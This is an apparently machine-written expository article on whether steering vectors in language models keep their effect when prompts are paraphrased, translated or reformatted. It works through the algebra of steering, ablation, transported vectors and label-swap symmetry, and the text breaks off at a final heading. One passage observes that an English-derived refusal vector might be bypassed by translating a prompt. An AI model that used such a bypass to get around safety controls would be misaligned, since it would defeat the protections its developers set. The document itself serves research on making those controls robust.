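# Do steering vectors work the same way when the input is paraphrased, translated or reformatted?

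## Steering vectors and changes of input that keep the meaning

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs in order to change its behaviour, for example to make the model more honest or less willing to help with a dangerous request. The method does not change the model's trained weights, and whoever runs the model can stop adding the vector at any time. Researchers usually compute the vector from one set of example prompts, often in English and in a single layout, and then apply it to any input. In doing so, they assume that the vector will have the same effect after someone rewords, translates or reformats the text.

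### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Braun (2026) describes the steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The model looks up a vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. Its layers then transform these vectors in sequence. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

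Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, while a small neural network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it, each part reads from a running sum and adds its own output back in, and they called this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum for one input as

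$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps.

The residual stream is a sum, so a vector added at layer 12 remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This is why simple addition can steer a model. Attention complicates steering because it draws on earlier tokens, which makes the activation at any token depend on all the text before it. If two prompts differ in their third word, their activations generally differ from that word onward, even where the remaining words are identical.

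### Making a steering vector and using it

Suppose the concept is honesty. In an example that Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, use to introduce the field, one set of prompts instructs the model to be honest and another instructs it to lie. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer and token (commonly the last token of the prompt), averages each set and subtracts:

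$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{-}).$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ are the honest prompts and $x_i^{-}$ the dishonest ones. This difference in means is a concept direction, along which activations differ when the concept is present. It becomes a steering vector once someone uses it to intervene.

The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common on average and keeps any average difference between them, relevant or not. Researchers therefore prefer matched pairs, such as the same question with an honest and a dishonest instruction in front. Even with matched pairs, if the prompts are multiple-choice questions and the honest answer is always option A, the vector will partly represent the letter A, so Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order of the options. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns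 more generally that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept.

Even with careful matching, the difference between the two sets may also depend on the language of the prompts. If every prompt is in English, the subtraction cancels the features of English that both sets share, but the result is still an average over English prompts, and German prompts might have produced a different one.

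With a vector in hand, the most common intervention is additive steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers usually choose its size by trial and error, since steering too weakly has no useful effect and steering too strongly spoils the text. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that this search can require hundreds of sampled responses for each vector.

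Ablation removes the concept direction instead of adding to it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v.$$

The fraction measures how far the activation already extends along $v$, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. What remains is perpendicular to $v$.

Suppose each activation has two components, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 2$. Additive steering moves the activation $(3, 4)$ to $(5, 4)$ and the activation $(-1, 4)$ to $(1, 4)$, so the difference between them remains. Ablation moves both to $(0, 4)$, regardless of how strongly the concept was present in each. A new wording that changes the starting activation can therefore affect the results of the two interventions differently.

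Adding a vector and ablating it also differ in where researchers apply them. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add the vector at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and every token. If they ablated it only once, later layers could write the same component back into the residual stream.

### Why one vector might serve every wording

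The usual justification for this is the linear representation hypothesis, that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made it precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They call a concept linear if the difference in activations points the same way for every pair of openings that differ only in that concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They define a corresponding condition for output word vectors, under which the vector from "king" to "queen" must be parallel to the vector from "roi" to "reine".

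They also proved that adding the direction would then raise the probability of the target concept (a female word over its male counterpart, for instance) without changing the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of it. Language is one of their examples of such a concept, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of language and gender.

If honesty is a direction, and wording and language can vary without affecting honesty, then the honesty direction found with one wording should be the same for all of them, and one would expect a single steering vector to work for every wording. Braun calls this property universality. For example, "man" minus "woman" should point roughly the same way as "Mann" minus "Frau" and "homme" minus "femme". He notes that without universality, a steering method would need separate controls for separate contexts. Barez and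 colleagues include universality in their definition of a concept, which they define as a unit of information that one can recognise as the same across different contexts.

However, the hypothesis implies only that the direction is shared, not the strength. In Park and colleagues' definition, the difference between two activations may be any positive multiple of the concept direction, and the multiple may vary from pair to pair. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), which studies image models, separates this version from a stricter one in which the whole displacement, including its length, is the same for every pair. Only the stricter version gives any reason to expect that an $\alpha$ tuned on English questions will also be right for German ones, and even a fixed displacement would not guarantee a fixed change in the model's answers.

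The proof also applies only to the final vector, from which the model directly computes its word probabilities. Researchers mostly steer in the middle layers. The layers between there and the output are nonlinear, and they process the steering vector together with the rest of the activation, which depends on the wording.

The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues cite much evidence against the strong version and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Geometry also gives a reason to doubt that concepts can be fully independent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which three independent concepts share a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so a push along one of them must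 disturb another. Real activation spaces have far more dimensions, but models may encode far more concepts than they have dimensions. If the honesty direction overlaps with the direction for formal English, a push towards honesty also pushes slightly towards formal English.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Weights to Activations* that steering does not need perfect linearity, only approximate linear structure that is stable enough for an intervention to have predictable effects. That seems right as a standard for practical use. But the standard requires, among other things, stability under changes of wording, which has to be shown with evidence rather than inferred from the hypothesis.

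### Paraphrase, translation and change of format

A meaning-preserving transformation is a change to the input that is meant to keep its content the same. The three kinds that matter most for steering are paraphrase, translation and reformatting.

| | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Can you tell me how to get coffee out of a cotton shirt? |
| Paraphrase | What is a good way to remove a coffee stain from a cotton shirt? |
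| Translation (German) | Können Sie mir sagen, wie ich Kaffee aus einem Baumwollhemd herausbekomme? |
| Change of format | How do you get coffee out of a cotton shirt? A: Rinse it in cold water. B: Iron it. Answer: |

Reformatting also includes changes that a human reader would hardly count as edits, such as a different layout or different markers around the user's message. These changes add or replace tokens, which alters the activations even though the request stays the same.

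None of the three changes keeps the meaning perfectly, though the differences don't matter for most purposes. The paraphrase in the table drops the polite "can you tell me", and "a good way" invites a recommendation where the original only asked for a method.

The German version had to use either "Sie", the formal word for "you", or "du", the familiar one, and this choice gives the model information about the speakers' relationship that the English doesn't. An accurate translation can also change the cultural content. "How much should I tip the waiter?" translates easily into Japanese, but tipping is not customary in Japan, so a sensible answer to a Japanese diner may be that no tip is due. Behaviours have the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that people refuse requests in every language, but how they refuse varies with language and culture.

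Such shifts are hard to catch, as their own data preparation shows. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages and checked the quality by translating the results back and comparing them with the originals. This is a reasonable test for garbled or missing content, but it would not reveal a change in formality, because the German "Sie" and "du" both come back as "you".

The multiple-choice version differs most from the original. It requires a single letter instead of a few sentences of advice, and it includes two candidate answers that the original did not contain. Steering succeeds in the original if the advice changes, but in the multiple-choice version it succeeds if some probability moves from the token "A" to the token "B". A claim that a vector had the same effect in both formats therefore needs a measure that makes sense for both.

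How much these differences matter depends on the concept. Swapping "Sie" for "du" is harmless to a vector for factual truth, but when the vector controls politeness, the swap changes the concept being studied. So a transformation keeps the meaning only with respect to some concept. When a vector stops working after translation, the vector may depend on English, or the translation may have changed the request.

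### Two routes

One can put the whole question as a comparison of two routes from an English question to a steered German result.

The first is to reword the input and then steer, for example by translating the question into German, running the model on the German text and adding $\alpha v$ at the chosen layer. People do this when they reuse an English vector on German input.

The second route is to steer, then reword. We run the model on the English question, add $\alpha v$, and then apply to the steered activation the change that translation makes to activations. If both routes produce the same activation, the two operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Whether they commute depends on how the change of input moves activations and on whether the concept direction moves with them. Whether the answers then change in the same way also depends on how the remaining layers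 process the added vector.

The second route is partly a thought experiment, since people translate texts, not activations. The closest practical equivalent is to steer the model on the English question, translate its answer into German, and compare that with its answer when steered on the German question. Comparing only these two answers can mislead, because the model may respond differently to the two versions even without steering. A better comparison is between the changes that steering makes in each language.

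The comparison matters in practice because people reuse vectors. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer, a software package for steering that comes with ready-made vectors for eight areas of use, including refusal and truthfulness. Someone who downloads such a vector will apply it to prompts that its makers never tried. Steering also appeals to people partly because prompting, the main lightweight alternative, is sensitive to phrasing, which Ostermann and colleagues list among its known weaknesses. Steering loses this advantage if its vectors are just as sensitive.

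Wrongly assuming that a steering vector still works when the input changes form would do the most harm in safety applications. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier research on refusal directions was mostly limited to English. A developer who extracts a refusal vector from English prompts, tests it on English prompts and then serves users who write in Thai is relying on the vector to work the same way in both languages. If it doesn't, the developer won't learn this from the English tests, and a user may be able to get around the control just by translating a prompt.

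## When adding or removing a direction commutes with a change of input

Whether the two routes end at the same activation depends on what the change of input does to activations. Call the change $g$, so that $gx$ is the reworded, translated or reformatted version of a prompt $x$. Let $h(x)$ be the activation at one layer and one agreed token, such as the last token of the prompt, since the two versions may differ in length. A simple assumption, which still leaves room for steering to fail, is

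$$h(gx) = A\,h(x) + b.$$

The matrix $A$ can rotate activations, stretch them or mix their components. The offset vector $b$ shifts every activation by the same amount. Mathematicians call a map of this form affine.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, studied the same assumption for images. They called image features equivariant under $g$ if one map turns the features of any image into the features of the transformed image, and invariant if that map changes nothing. Their simplest example is a hand-designed descriptor that lists the edge directions in each small patch of a picture. Mirroring the picture only reorders the descriptor's entries, so $A$ is a permutation matrix and $b$ is zero. They also noted that such a map must exist whenever the image can be recovered from its features. The assumption therefore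 adds only that the map is simple and that the same one works for every input.

For a language model this is at best an approximation, and its accuracy can only be found by measurement. The algebra below assumes it holds, but doesn't require paraphrases or translations to form a symmetry group, in which every change has an exact inverse.

### Adding a vector

Take the first route, rewording and then steering. The model computes $Ah + b$ on the reworded prompt, and steering adds $\alpha v$:

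$$Ah + b + \alpha v.$$

On the second route, steering comes first and the change of input then acts on the steered activation:

$$A(h + \alpha v) + b = Ah + b + \alpha Av.$$

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

$$\alpha\,(v - Av).$$

The gap does not depend on $h$ or $b$, so it is the same for every prompt and grows in proportion to the steering strength. For any nonzero $\alpha$, the two operations commute exactly when $Av = v$. This condition restricts only what $A$ does along $v$, so translation could change most of what an activation contains and still commute with adding an English honesty vector, as long as $A$ left that vector unchanged.

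If $A$ is the identity, then $Av = v$ for every $v$, so a change of input that only shifts activations, by an offset of any size, commutes with adding a steering vector. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, fit a series of increasingly flexible maps between a model's activations on the same content under two different instructions. The simplest map is a pure offset. The next adds rotation and uniform stretching, and from that map onward $Av$ can differ from $v$, so adding a fixed steering vector may no longer commute with the change of input.

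*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits a rotation between a model's activations in English and in another language, after subtracting each language's average. Such a rotation need not move $v$. In two dimensions, every rotation other than a full turn moves every nonzero vector, but in three dimensions a rotation leaves its axis in place, and in thousands of dimensions it can leave many directions in place. Adding $v$ commutes with the rotation only if $v$ lies along one of these directions.

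### A worked example

Let $v = (1, 0)$, $h = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha = 2$. Let $A$ be the anticlockwise rotation by 90 degrees, which sends $(p, q)$ to $(-q, p)$, and let $b = (0, 2)$.

- **Reword, then steer.** The rotation sends $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, the offset brings it to $(-1, 3)$, and adding $2v$ gives $(1, 3)$.
- **Steer, then reword.** Adding $2v$ to $(1, 1)$ gives $(3, 1)$, the rotation sends this to $(-1, 3)$, and the offset brings it to $(-1, 5)$.

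The difference is $(2, -2)$, which matches the formula, since $Av = (0, 1)$ and $2(v - Av) = (2, -2)$. Its length is 2.83, which is greater than the push's length of 2. Rewording the prompts moved the concept from the first component to the second, but the fixed vector still pushes along the first.

If we replace the rotation with the identity and keep the offset, both orders end at $(3, 3)$. Rewording first goes through $(1, 3)$, and steering first goes through $(3, 1)$.

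### The transported vector

When $Av \neq v$, adding $\alpha Av$ to the reworded prompt instead of $\alpha v$ makes the two routes agree. Both then give $Ah + b + \alpha Av$, for any $A$ and $b$. $Av$ is the transported vector. In the example it is $(0, 1)$, and adding twice that to $(-1, 3)$ gives $(-1, 5)$, the same result as steering before rewording.

The offset $b$ does not affect a steering vector because the vector is a difference between two activations, and adding $b$ to both leaves their difference unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive the same rule for transferring a vector from one model to another. Their $A$ relates two models' activations on the same text, while here $A$ relates one model's activations on two versions of a text. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models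 With Model Stitching*, also transfer steering vectors using the matrix alone.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead computes the carried vector as $Av + p$, where $p$ is the offset of its fitted map. By the argument above, this adds an extra $\alpha p$ to every activation regardless of the concept, so even a steering vector of zero would shift the activations. The error has little effect if $p$ is short compared with $Av$.

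Sadeghi and Becker's results show that the choice of rule matters in practice. They fitted a map for each ordered pair of three models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) on 12,800 neutral texts. They then used the displacement rule to carry difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from each model into the other two, which makes 12 cases. As a control, they carried the same vectors by the rule that is correct for classifiers (discussed below, with thresholds). The vectors steered better under the displacement rule in all 12 cases. For example, when they carried Gemma's truthfulness vector into Llama, it had 62% of the effect of Llama's own vector under the displacement rule, but steered slightly in the wrong direction under the classifier rule.

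Even under the correct rule, the carried vectors had only 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. The transported vector commutes perfectly if one knows the true $A$, but the researchers had to estimate it. Their maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text and only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so part of the loss may come from errors in the maps. Chen and colleagues took vectors that set the language of the answer and carried them from a small Gemma model to a larger one. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between. A map that fits well on average can evidently still be wrong about a particular direction.

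### Recomputing the vector instead

For paraphrase and translation there is a way to get the transported vector without estimating $A$ at all. Reword every example in both sets and take the difference in means again:

$$v_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(A\,h(x_i^{+}) + b\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(A\,h(x_i^{-}) + b\right) = Av.$$

The two offsets cancel, and the matrix factors out of the sums. Recomputing the vector requires only the reworded examples and two averages, which is much less work than estimating $A$. With activations of 4,096 entries, $A$ has nearly 17 million entries.

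It also lets us test the commuting condition directly, by computing one vector from English prompts and another from their German translations. If the assumption holds, the second vector is $Av$, and adding the English vector $v$ commutes with translation into German exactly when the two vectors are equal. The test uses translations of the same prompts because different samples of prompts would give somewhat different vectors even within one language.

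The calculation assumes that both sets of examples undergo the same change. Suppose a translation system renders harmless requests fluently but harmful ones stiffly. The harmful and harmless sets then have different offsets, $b^{+}$ and $b^{-}$, and the recomputed vector is $Av + (b^{+} - b^{-})$. The English and German vectors would differ even if $A$ left $v$ unchanged, because the German one would include the difference in translation quality. Errors in the affine map's fit to individual prompts can also alter the recomputed vector, since they average out only if they are unrelated to the concept.

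### Removing a direction

Ablation requires more. To keep the formulas short, let $v$ have length 1, so that ablation takes $h$ to $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$. Rewording and then ablating gives

$$Ah + b - \big(v \cdot (Ah + b)\big)\,v,$$

and ablating and then rewording gives

$$Ah + b - (v \cdot h)\,Av.$$

The two agree when $(v \cdot h)\,Av = \big(v \cdot (Ah + b)\big)\,v$ for every $h$. Setting $h = 0$ gives $v \cdot b = 0$, so the offset $b$ must be perpendicular to $v$. Setting $h = v$ then gives $Av = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, so $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$, a vector that $A$ only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Substituting both results into the equation leaves $v \cdot Ah = \lambda\,(v \cdot h)$ for every $h$. This means that $A^{\top}v = \lambda v$, so $v$ is also an eigenvector of the transpose of $A$, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged.

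The condition on the transpose is the less familiar one. It rules out leakage, where the change of input turns some other content into a component along $v$. Suppose the first component of an activation is refusal and the second is formality, and that rewording adds the formality component to the refusal component:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (1, 0), \qquad b = 0.$$

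Here $Av = v$, so additive steering commutes with rewording, but ablation does not. Ablating $(3, 4)$ gives $(0, 4)$, and rewording then gives $(4, 4)$, which reintroduces a refusal component of 4. Rewording first takes $(3, 4)$ to $(7, 4)$, and ablation then gives $(0, 4)$, with a refusal component of 0.

Ablation is less restrictive than additive steering in one respect. Additive steering requires $\lambda = 1$, but ablation allows any $\lambda$ because it removes the whole component along the direction, whatever its length or sign.

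A pure offset can also stop ablation from commuting with rewording. With $A$ the identity, $b = (5, 0)$ and the same $v$, ablating $(3, 4)$ and then rewording gives $(5, 4)$, while rewording first gives $(8, 4)$, which ablation turns into $(0, 4)$. Treating $(0, 4)$ as successful removal and $(5, 4)$ as a failure assumes that a component of zero means the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that it usually doesn't, since typical activations lie far from zero and the normal level of most behaviours isn't "none".

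Their remedy is to choose a reference point, the average activation $r^{-}$ on examples without the behaviour, and to set the component along $v$ to the value it has there:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v + (v \cdot r^{-})\,v.$$

They can then add a multiple of the steering vector. In a test on ten models, this controlled refusal more precisely than addition alone. One of the ten, a recurrent RWKV model, produced gibberish under plain ablation but fluent text under the corrected version.

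The correction by Marshall and colleagues also deals with offsets from rewording, although they were comparing harmful with harmless prompts. Suppose the original examples without refusal average 1 along $v$. With the offset of 5, the reworded ones average 6. The corrected operation sets the component of $(3, 4)$ along $v$ to 1, giving $(1, 4)$, which rewording moves to $(6, 4)$. Rewording first gives $(8, 4)$, and setting its component to 6 also gives $(6, 4)$. The two orders agree only if someone recomputes the reference point on reworded examples. With the original reference of 1, rewording first ends at $(1, 4)$, and the full gap of 5 returns.

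### Thresholds and scores

Some methods steer only when a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations, gives a high enough score. Sadeghi and Becker do this in one of their experiments, pushing a model towards "I don't know" only on questions that a probe flags. If the score is the projection $v \cdot h$, then after a change of input it becomes

$$v \cdot (Ah + b) = (A^{\top}v) \cdot h + v \cdot b.$$

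Even if $A$ is the identity, every score moves by $v \cdot b$. Suppose harmful requests score 3 in English, harmless ones score 1 and the threshold is 2. An offset of 1.5 along $v$ raises the scores to 4.5 and 2.5, so the system flags everything. Ranking measures, which are common in research on probes (Sadeghi and Becker use one too), cannot detect this failure because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Setting the threshold as a percentile of scores on reworded text would fix it, since the percentile moves with the scores.

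The formula also shows why a probe needs a different transport rule from a steering vector. To give the same ranking on reworded text as $v$ gave on the original, a new probe $w$ must satisfy $A^{\top}w = v$, whereas the steering vector becomes $Av$. These are the same if $A$ is a rotation but can otherwise differ a lot. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the rule for probes, they kept 86% to 91%. Ablation depends on both rules because it measures how much of $v$ an activation contains and then subtracts that component.

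| Operation | Condition on $A$ | Condition on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add the fixed vector $\alpha v$ | $Av = v$ | none |
| Add the transported vector $\alpha Av$ | none | none |
| Ablate $v$ | $Av = \lambda v$ and $A^{\top}v = \lambda v$ | $v \cdot b = 0$ |
| Compare $v \cdot h$ with a fixed threshold (scores stay the same) | $A^{\top}v = v$ | $v \cdot b = 0$ |

In the first two rows, $\alpha$ is a constant. Sadeghi and Becker instead make the push proportional to the length of the activation. An offset then affects addition too, because $h + b$ and $h$ generally have different lengths, so the same setting pushes more or less strongly on reworded text.

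### From cosine similarity to a gap

Researchers who compare two steering vectors usually report their cosine similarity $c$. If $v$ has length 1 and $A$ preserves lengths, as a rotation does, then the cosine between $v$ and $Av$ determines the gap:

$$\lVert v - Av \rVert^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,(v \cdot Av) = 2 - 2c.$$

As a share of the push, the distance between the ends of the two routes is therefore $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$.

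| Cosine similarity $c$ | Relative gap $\sqrt{2-2c}$ |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.00 | 1.41 |

Even at a cosine of 0.9, the gap between the two routes' endpoints is almost half the length of the push, and at 0.5 it equals the full length. In the worked example, the cosine is 0 and the push has length 2, so the gap is 1.414 times 2, which matches the 2.83 found there.

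Steering can still work when the gap is large. If $c$ is the cosine between the fixed push and the transported vector, the push has a part along the transported vector, with relative size $c$, and a perpendicular part, with relative size $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. At a cosine of 0.9, the push along the correct direction has 90% of its intended size, and the perpendicular push is 44%. Steering could then work almost as well as before, but with side effects unless the perpendicular part happens to be harmless.

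It is also hard to say what counts as a high cosine. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and any two differences between averages may share those directions. Their cosine may therefore be well above that of two random vectors with 4,096 entries, which is typically within a few hundredths of zero. Sadeghi and Becker checked this by shuffling the concept labels before computing the source model's vector, which should destroy the concept. In 10 of their 12 cases, the real carried vector had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.81 with the target's own vector, above what shuffling produced. But the 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines was as high as 0.66 in some cases, so a cosine of 0.6 could be strong evidence of a shared direction or no evidence at all, depending on this baseline.

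Cosine similarity ignores length. If $A$ stretches $v$ by a factor $s$, the relative gap becomes $\sqrt{1 + s^2 - 2sc}$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity. With $s = 2$ and $c = 1$, the gap is as long as the added vector.

### Same direction, same activation, same behaviour

A steering vector can "work the same" after rewording in three senses. The weakest geometrical claim is that the original vector and the one recomputed from the reworded inputs point in the same direction. A stronger claim is that steering and then rewording gives the same activation as rewording and then steering. Users mostly care about a third claim, that steering has the same effect on the answers.

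Comparing answers needs a rule for which outputs correspond. Write $F_x$ for everything the model does after the steered layer when the prompt is $x$, and $T$ for the change of output that matches $g$. Behaviour then agrees when

$$F_{gx}\big(h(gx) + \alpha v\big) = T\,F_x\big(h(x) + \alpha v\big).$$

When the input is translated into French, $T$ maps "I can't help with that" to a French refusal, so a French refusal counts as a refusal. If reformatting swaps options A and B in a multiple-choice question, $T$ must swap the letters too, so steering that pushes the answer from A to B in the original should push it from B to A in the reformatted version. Exact equality is too strict a test for free text, so in practice researchers compare a score such as the share of refusals, though coarser scores make agreement easier to find.

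Two vectors with the same direction can produce different activations because their lengths can differ, as Park and colleagues' definition of a linear concept allows. If $Av = 2v$, adding the old vector $v$ shifts the activation half as far as adding the transported vector $Av$.

Even when the steered activations correspond, the model's behaviour may not. When $Av = v$, the steered activation on the reworded prompt is $A(h + \alpha v) + b$, the exact counterpart of the one on the original prompt. For the answers to correspond too, the later layers must treat the two activations as counterparts. They may not, because attention in those layers also depends on the earlier tokens, which differ between the prompts, so $F_{gx}$ and $F_x$ are different functions. If a model answers a question the same way in English and French without steering, its later layers treat the ordinary activations as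 counterparts. This may not hold under steering, which may move the activation to a place that no ordinary prompt reaches.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model on one instruction and, at a single layer, replaced the activation at the last token with the exact activation that another instruction produces there. They treat the resulting output as a ceiling on what their fitted maps could achieve. They distinguish it from the output of running the second instruction, because everything around the replaced activation still comes from the first.

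Similar behaviour on a reworded prompt doesn't show that the steering direction is unchanged, because different vectors can have the same effect on the output. For a small push, the output changes by roughly $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly the output responds to each component of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if $Ju = 0$ for some vector $u$, then $v$ and $v + u$ have the same effect, since $J(v + u) = Jv$. On a reworded prompt, the fixed vector $v$ and the transported vector $Av$ therefore have the same first-order effect whenever $J(v - Av) = 0$. This is a weaker requirement than $Av = v$, and it can hold even when $v$ and $Av$ are far apart.

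To test this on real models, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors for five traits in two models, using both the difference in means and the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 (sentiment in Llama, an angle of about 123 degrees) to 0.32, yet classifiers scored the steered texts almost alike. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors will also give similar scores if neither has much effect.

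Sadeghi and Becker's results are harder to dismiss because the study measured how far each vector shifted the model towards positive words. Sentiment vectors transferred from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.02 or lower with Gemma's own sentiment vector, yet had at least 70% of that vector's effect. Gemma's own vector was probably a poor estimate of the sentiment direction. Most of its length lay along directions unrelated to sentiment, and a cosine counts those directions as much as the relevant ones.

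## What group theory can and cannot say about paraphrase and translation

So far, each change of input has had its own matrix, unrelated to any other. But some edits to a prompt are related. Doing one twice may restore the original, and doing two in a row may give a third edit of the same kind. Group theory is the mathematics of such families of edits. When a family forms a group, we can determine exactly which interventions work the same way on every version of a prompt. Reorderings of the options in a multiple-choice question form a group, but paraphrases and translations don't, so only part of the theory applies to them.

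### Swapping two answer labels

In its multiple-choice form, the coffee question has "Rinse it in cold water" as option A and "Iron it" as option B. The edit $s$ swaps the two answers, so that "Iron it" becomes option A. Applying $s$ twice restores the original prompt, token for token. Together with $e$, the edit that changes nothing, $s$ forms a group with two elements.

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, give the standard definition of a group. It is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. In longer combinations, the placement of brackets makes no difference, so $(fg)k = f(gk)$. A group acts on prompts if each element turns prompts into prompts and a combined element has the same effect as applying its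 parts in turn. A prompt's orbit is the set of versions the group can turn it into, which here has two members.

A group representation carries this structure over to activations. *EquiVLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, defines it as a map that assigns an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$. The matrix for a combination of two elements must be the product of their matrices, so $\rho(gk) = \rho(g)\rho(k)$. For the label swap, $\rho(e)$ is the identity matrix $I$, and $\rho(s)$ is some matrix $S$ with $S^2 = I$.

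That one equation is enough to split any vector into two parts:

$$v_{+} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v + Sv), \qquad v_{-} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v - Sv).$$

Applying $S$ leaves $v_{+}$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $v_{-}$. The whole activation space splits in the same way, into a subspace that $S$ leaves unchanged and a subspace where it reverses the sign of every vector. Adding a fixed vector $\alpha v$ commutes with the swap only if $Sv = v$, which requires $v_{-}$ to be zero. Otherwise, steering before the swap and steering after it give activations that differ by $2\alpha v_{-}$.

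Suppose the first component of an activation stands for honesty and the second for a leaning towards the letter A over B. The swap keeps the first and reverses the second. If the honest answer was A in most of the examples, the steering vector might be $v = (3, 1)$, with $v_{+} = (3, 0)$ and $v_{-} = (0, 1)$. Its second component pushes towards A in both versions of the coffee question, even though A is rinsing in the original and ironing after the swap.

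Including every example question in both orders fixes the problem. The difference in means is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(v + Sv)$, which is exactly $v_{+}$. Randomising the order, as Wehner and colleagues advise, gives approximately the same result.

The argument still holds if the swap adds an offset. If $h(sx) = Sh(x) + b$, then swapping twice adds $Sb + b$, which must be zero because two swaps restore the original prompt. The offset therefore lies entirely in the part that changes sign, and measuring activations from $b/2$ removes it. The label swap can't be a pure offset, because two swaps would then move every activation by $2b$.

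The same averaging works on a model's outputs. *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (2026) describes a model that infers logical rules from examples $X$ with labels $Y$ of 0 or 1. Its prediction $R$ may depend on which class carries the label 1. The remedy is to run it twice, once with the labels flipped, and take

$$R_{\text{avg}}(X, Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(X, Y) + 1 - R(X, 1 - Y)\big).$$

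Flipping the labels turns $R_{\text{avg}}$ into $1 - R_{\text{avg}}$, however biased $R$ was.

The "1 −" in that formula matters because the answer has to change with the labels. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B 500 multiple-choice questions with the four options in different orders. Its answer depended on the order for a quarter of the questions. A single pass in the original order was right 91.8% of the time. A vote over 16 orders was right 94.6% of the time when they first converted each letter back to the option it stood for. When they counted the raw letters instead, the vote scored 24.4%, about what guessing would score.

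The part that changes sign is not always an error, because the model eventually has to print a letter. Near the output, a push towards the honest option is a push towards A in one order and towards B in the other. An honesty vector from a late layer may therefore lie mostly in $v_{-}$, and averaging over both orders would cancel most of it. One would then have to use the transported vector $Sv$ on swapped prompts, or steer at an earlier layer. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result in models that take both images and text that fits this account. When the options changed places, 10.1% of the change in activations lay along the directions that affect the choice of answer, compared with 2.2% for paraphrases and different views of the image.

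All this assumes that $S$ exists. Sun's *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) states that a change of input has a counterpart on activations exactly when any two inputs that share an activation still share one after the change. In Sun's simplest example, a system stores only the first of two numbers, and the transformation swaps them. One can read the first number perfectly from the stored state, but cannot compute the state after the swap, because that requires the second number. A last-token activation that recorded only the text of option A would fail in the same way. Correct outputs don't prove that $S$ exists either. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), a study of how transformers classify from examples in the prompt, points out that a model can respond correctly to every relabelling while its internal activations look disordered.

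### Averaging over a larger group

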